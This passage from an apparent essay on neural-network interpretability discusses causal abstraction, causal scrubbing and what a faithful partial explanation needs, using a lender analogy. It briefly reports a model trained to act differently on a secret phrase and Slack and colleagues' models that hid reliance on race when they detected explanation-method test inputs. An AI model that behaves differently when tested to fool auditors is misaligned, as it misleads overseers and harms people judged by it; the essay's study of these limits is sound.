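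Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2023) used a version of this method on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights. They asked it whether a price lay between two limits. They found that the model computed separately whether the price was above the lower limit and whether it was below the upper one. This account still fit the model when they changed the instructions in the prompt.

To run such a test, researchers have to find where in the activations the network stores each intermediate result, usually by training a search procedure. Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, every network matches every algorithm if the procedure may use any mapping between activations and the steps of the account. They also obtained perfect accuracy on the task with Mary and John from language models with random weights, which can't do the task on their own, so the accuracy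 came from the mapping rather than the network.

Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear mappings. A high score then means more, but the method assumes that networks store information linearly. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues (2023) found that even with linear mappings, a swap can change the output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. The researcher would then mistake a way to control the network for the way the network works.

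### Whether anyone can know that the remainder is harmless

A harder objection to partial explanations is that knowing a part is safe to leave out seems to require understanding it. Anyone who understood all the omitted parts would have a complete explanation, and nobody has one for a large network. So it seems that nobody can say the omitted parts are harmless.

People can measure what something does without understanding it. Suppose an investigator knows that the lender's formula uses income and two other entries, but not what those two entries mean. She can keep Ann's income fixed, replace the other two entries with those of randomly chosen applicants, and see how often the decision changes. If half of all applicants live in listed postcodes, the decision changes half the time. She now knows that "because of her income" leaves out something important, although she doesn't know what. If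 she also keeps the second entry fixed, the decision never changes, so the third entry makes no difference in Ann's case.

Researchers can do the same with a network. In 2022, Redwood Research described a test called causal scrubbing, which replaces every activation that an explanation treats as irrelevant with the corresponding activation from another input, and measures how much worse the network performs. If it performs about as well as before, the explanation has probably not left out anything important to the task. Nanda and colleagues ran a similar test on the network that adds modulo 113. They removed the part of the scores that their explanation did not cover, and the network's performance improved.

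Such measurements can miss things in several ways. One is that an average says little about rare cases. If 98 per cent of applicants live in listed postcodes, replacing Ann's postcode at random changes the decision only 2 per cent of the time. The postcode then looks almost harmless, but it shuts everyone in the other 2 per cent out of a loan. More testing helps only up to a point. If *n* random tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about

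3/n

with 95 per cent confidence. After 3,000 successful tests, the explanation might still fail on one input in a thousand, which would be a million failures for a model that answers a billion prompts. Even this limit assumes that the tests resemble the prompts the model will receive. It would not cover a model that someone had trained to behave differently when it sees a secret phrase.

Another problem arises when either of two causes is enough to produce the outcome, as with the two smoking pans. Carl has a savings account but no steady income, and his postcode is not on the list, so he scores −3.5. A steady income would raise his score to −0.5, and a listed postcode would raise it to −1.5. The lender would still refuse him in both cases, so an investigator would have to change both entries at once to discover either reason.

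Networks have backups of this kind. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues removed the attention components that GPT-2 uses to supply the right name in the task with Mary and John. They found that other components took over and the model could still do the task. Researchers can test combinations of parts, but 30 parts have more than a billion combinations. Searching for the most damaging combinations, as Bushnaq and colleagues did, is much better than removing parts at random, although a search can miss the worst one.

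Omitted parts can also cancel each other out. If one adds 2 to a score and another subtracts 2, removing both changes nothing, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that neither has any effect. Replacing parts of an input or activation can also produce combinations that never occur in ordinary use. Dylan Slack and colleagues (2020, cited by Lyu and colleagues) exploited this. They built models that relied on race when given real data but switched to a harmless feature when they detected the artificial inputs that two popular explanation methods use for testing. The methods then reported the harmless feature as the reason for the decisions.

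The size of an effect doesn't show whether it is acceptable. An investigator who finds that an unidentified factor changes 2 per cent of decisions can't tell from that figure whether the factor is a harmless technicality or a postcode that stands in for race. If the part an explanation leaves out measurably affects decisions about people, someone has to find out what it contains.

### What a partial explanation needs

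The lender has an obvious reason to tell Ann about her income and keep quiet about the postcodes. Every word of its explanation can be true and survive every test, and she will still be misled. So truth is not enough, and it also matters who decides what to leave out. A faithful but incomplete explanation is a reasonable thing to aim for if it meets four conditions:

1. It states the question it answers, including the contrast and the range of inputs it covers.
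2. Each of its causal claims has passed an intervention.
3. It reports how much the remainder affects the output, how someone measured this, and the worst case they found.
4. Nobody with an interest in the answer chose what to leave out.

The lender could meet the last condition by following a fixed rule, such as naming every entry that would have reversed the decision if changed, alone or together with others. Its letter to Ann would then say: "We accept people who have a steady income and live in a listed postcode, and refuse everyone else. You met both conditions. Nothing else in your application could have changed our decision." The letter still leaves out the formula, but Ann could work out from it why Ben did not get a loan.

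Anthropic's explanation of the answer "Austin" meets some of these conditions. It answers a clear question (why the model said "Austin" and not "Sacramento"), and an intervention supported its claim about Texas. The researchers disclosed the error nodes in their diagrams. But they work for the company that makes the model, and they chose which examples to publish. Outside researchers could remove the doubt this creates by choosing the prompts themselves and publishing both failures and successes.
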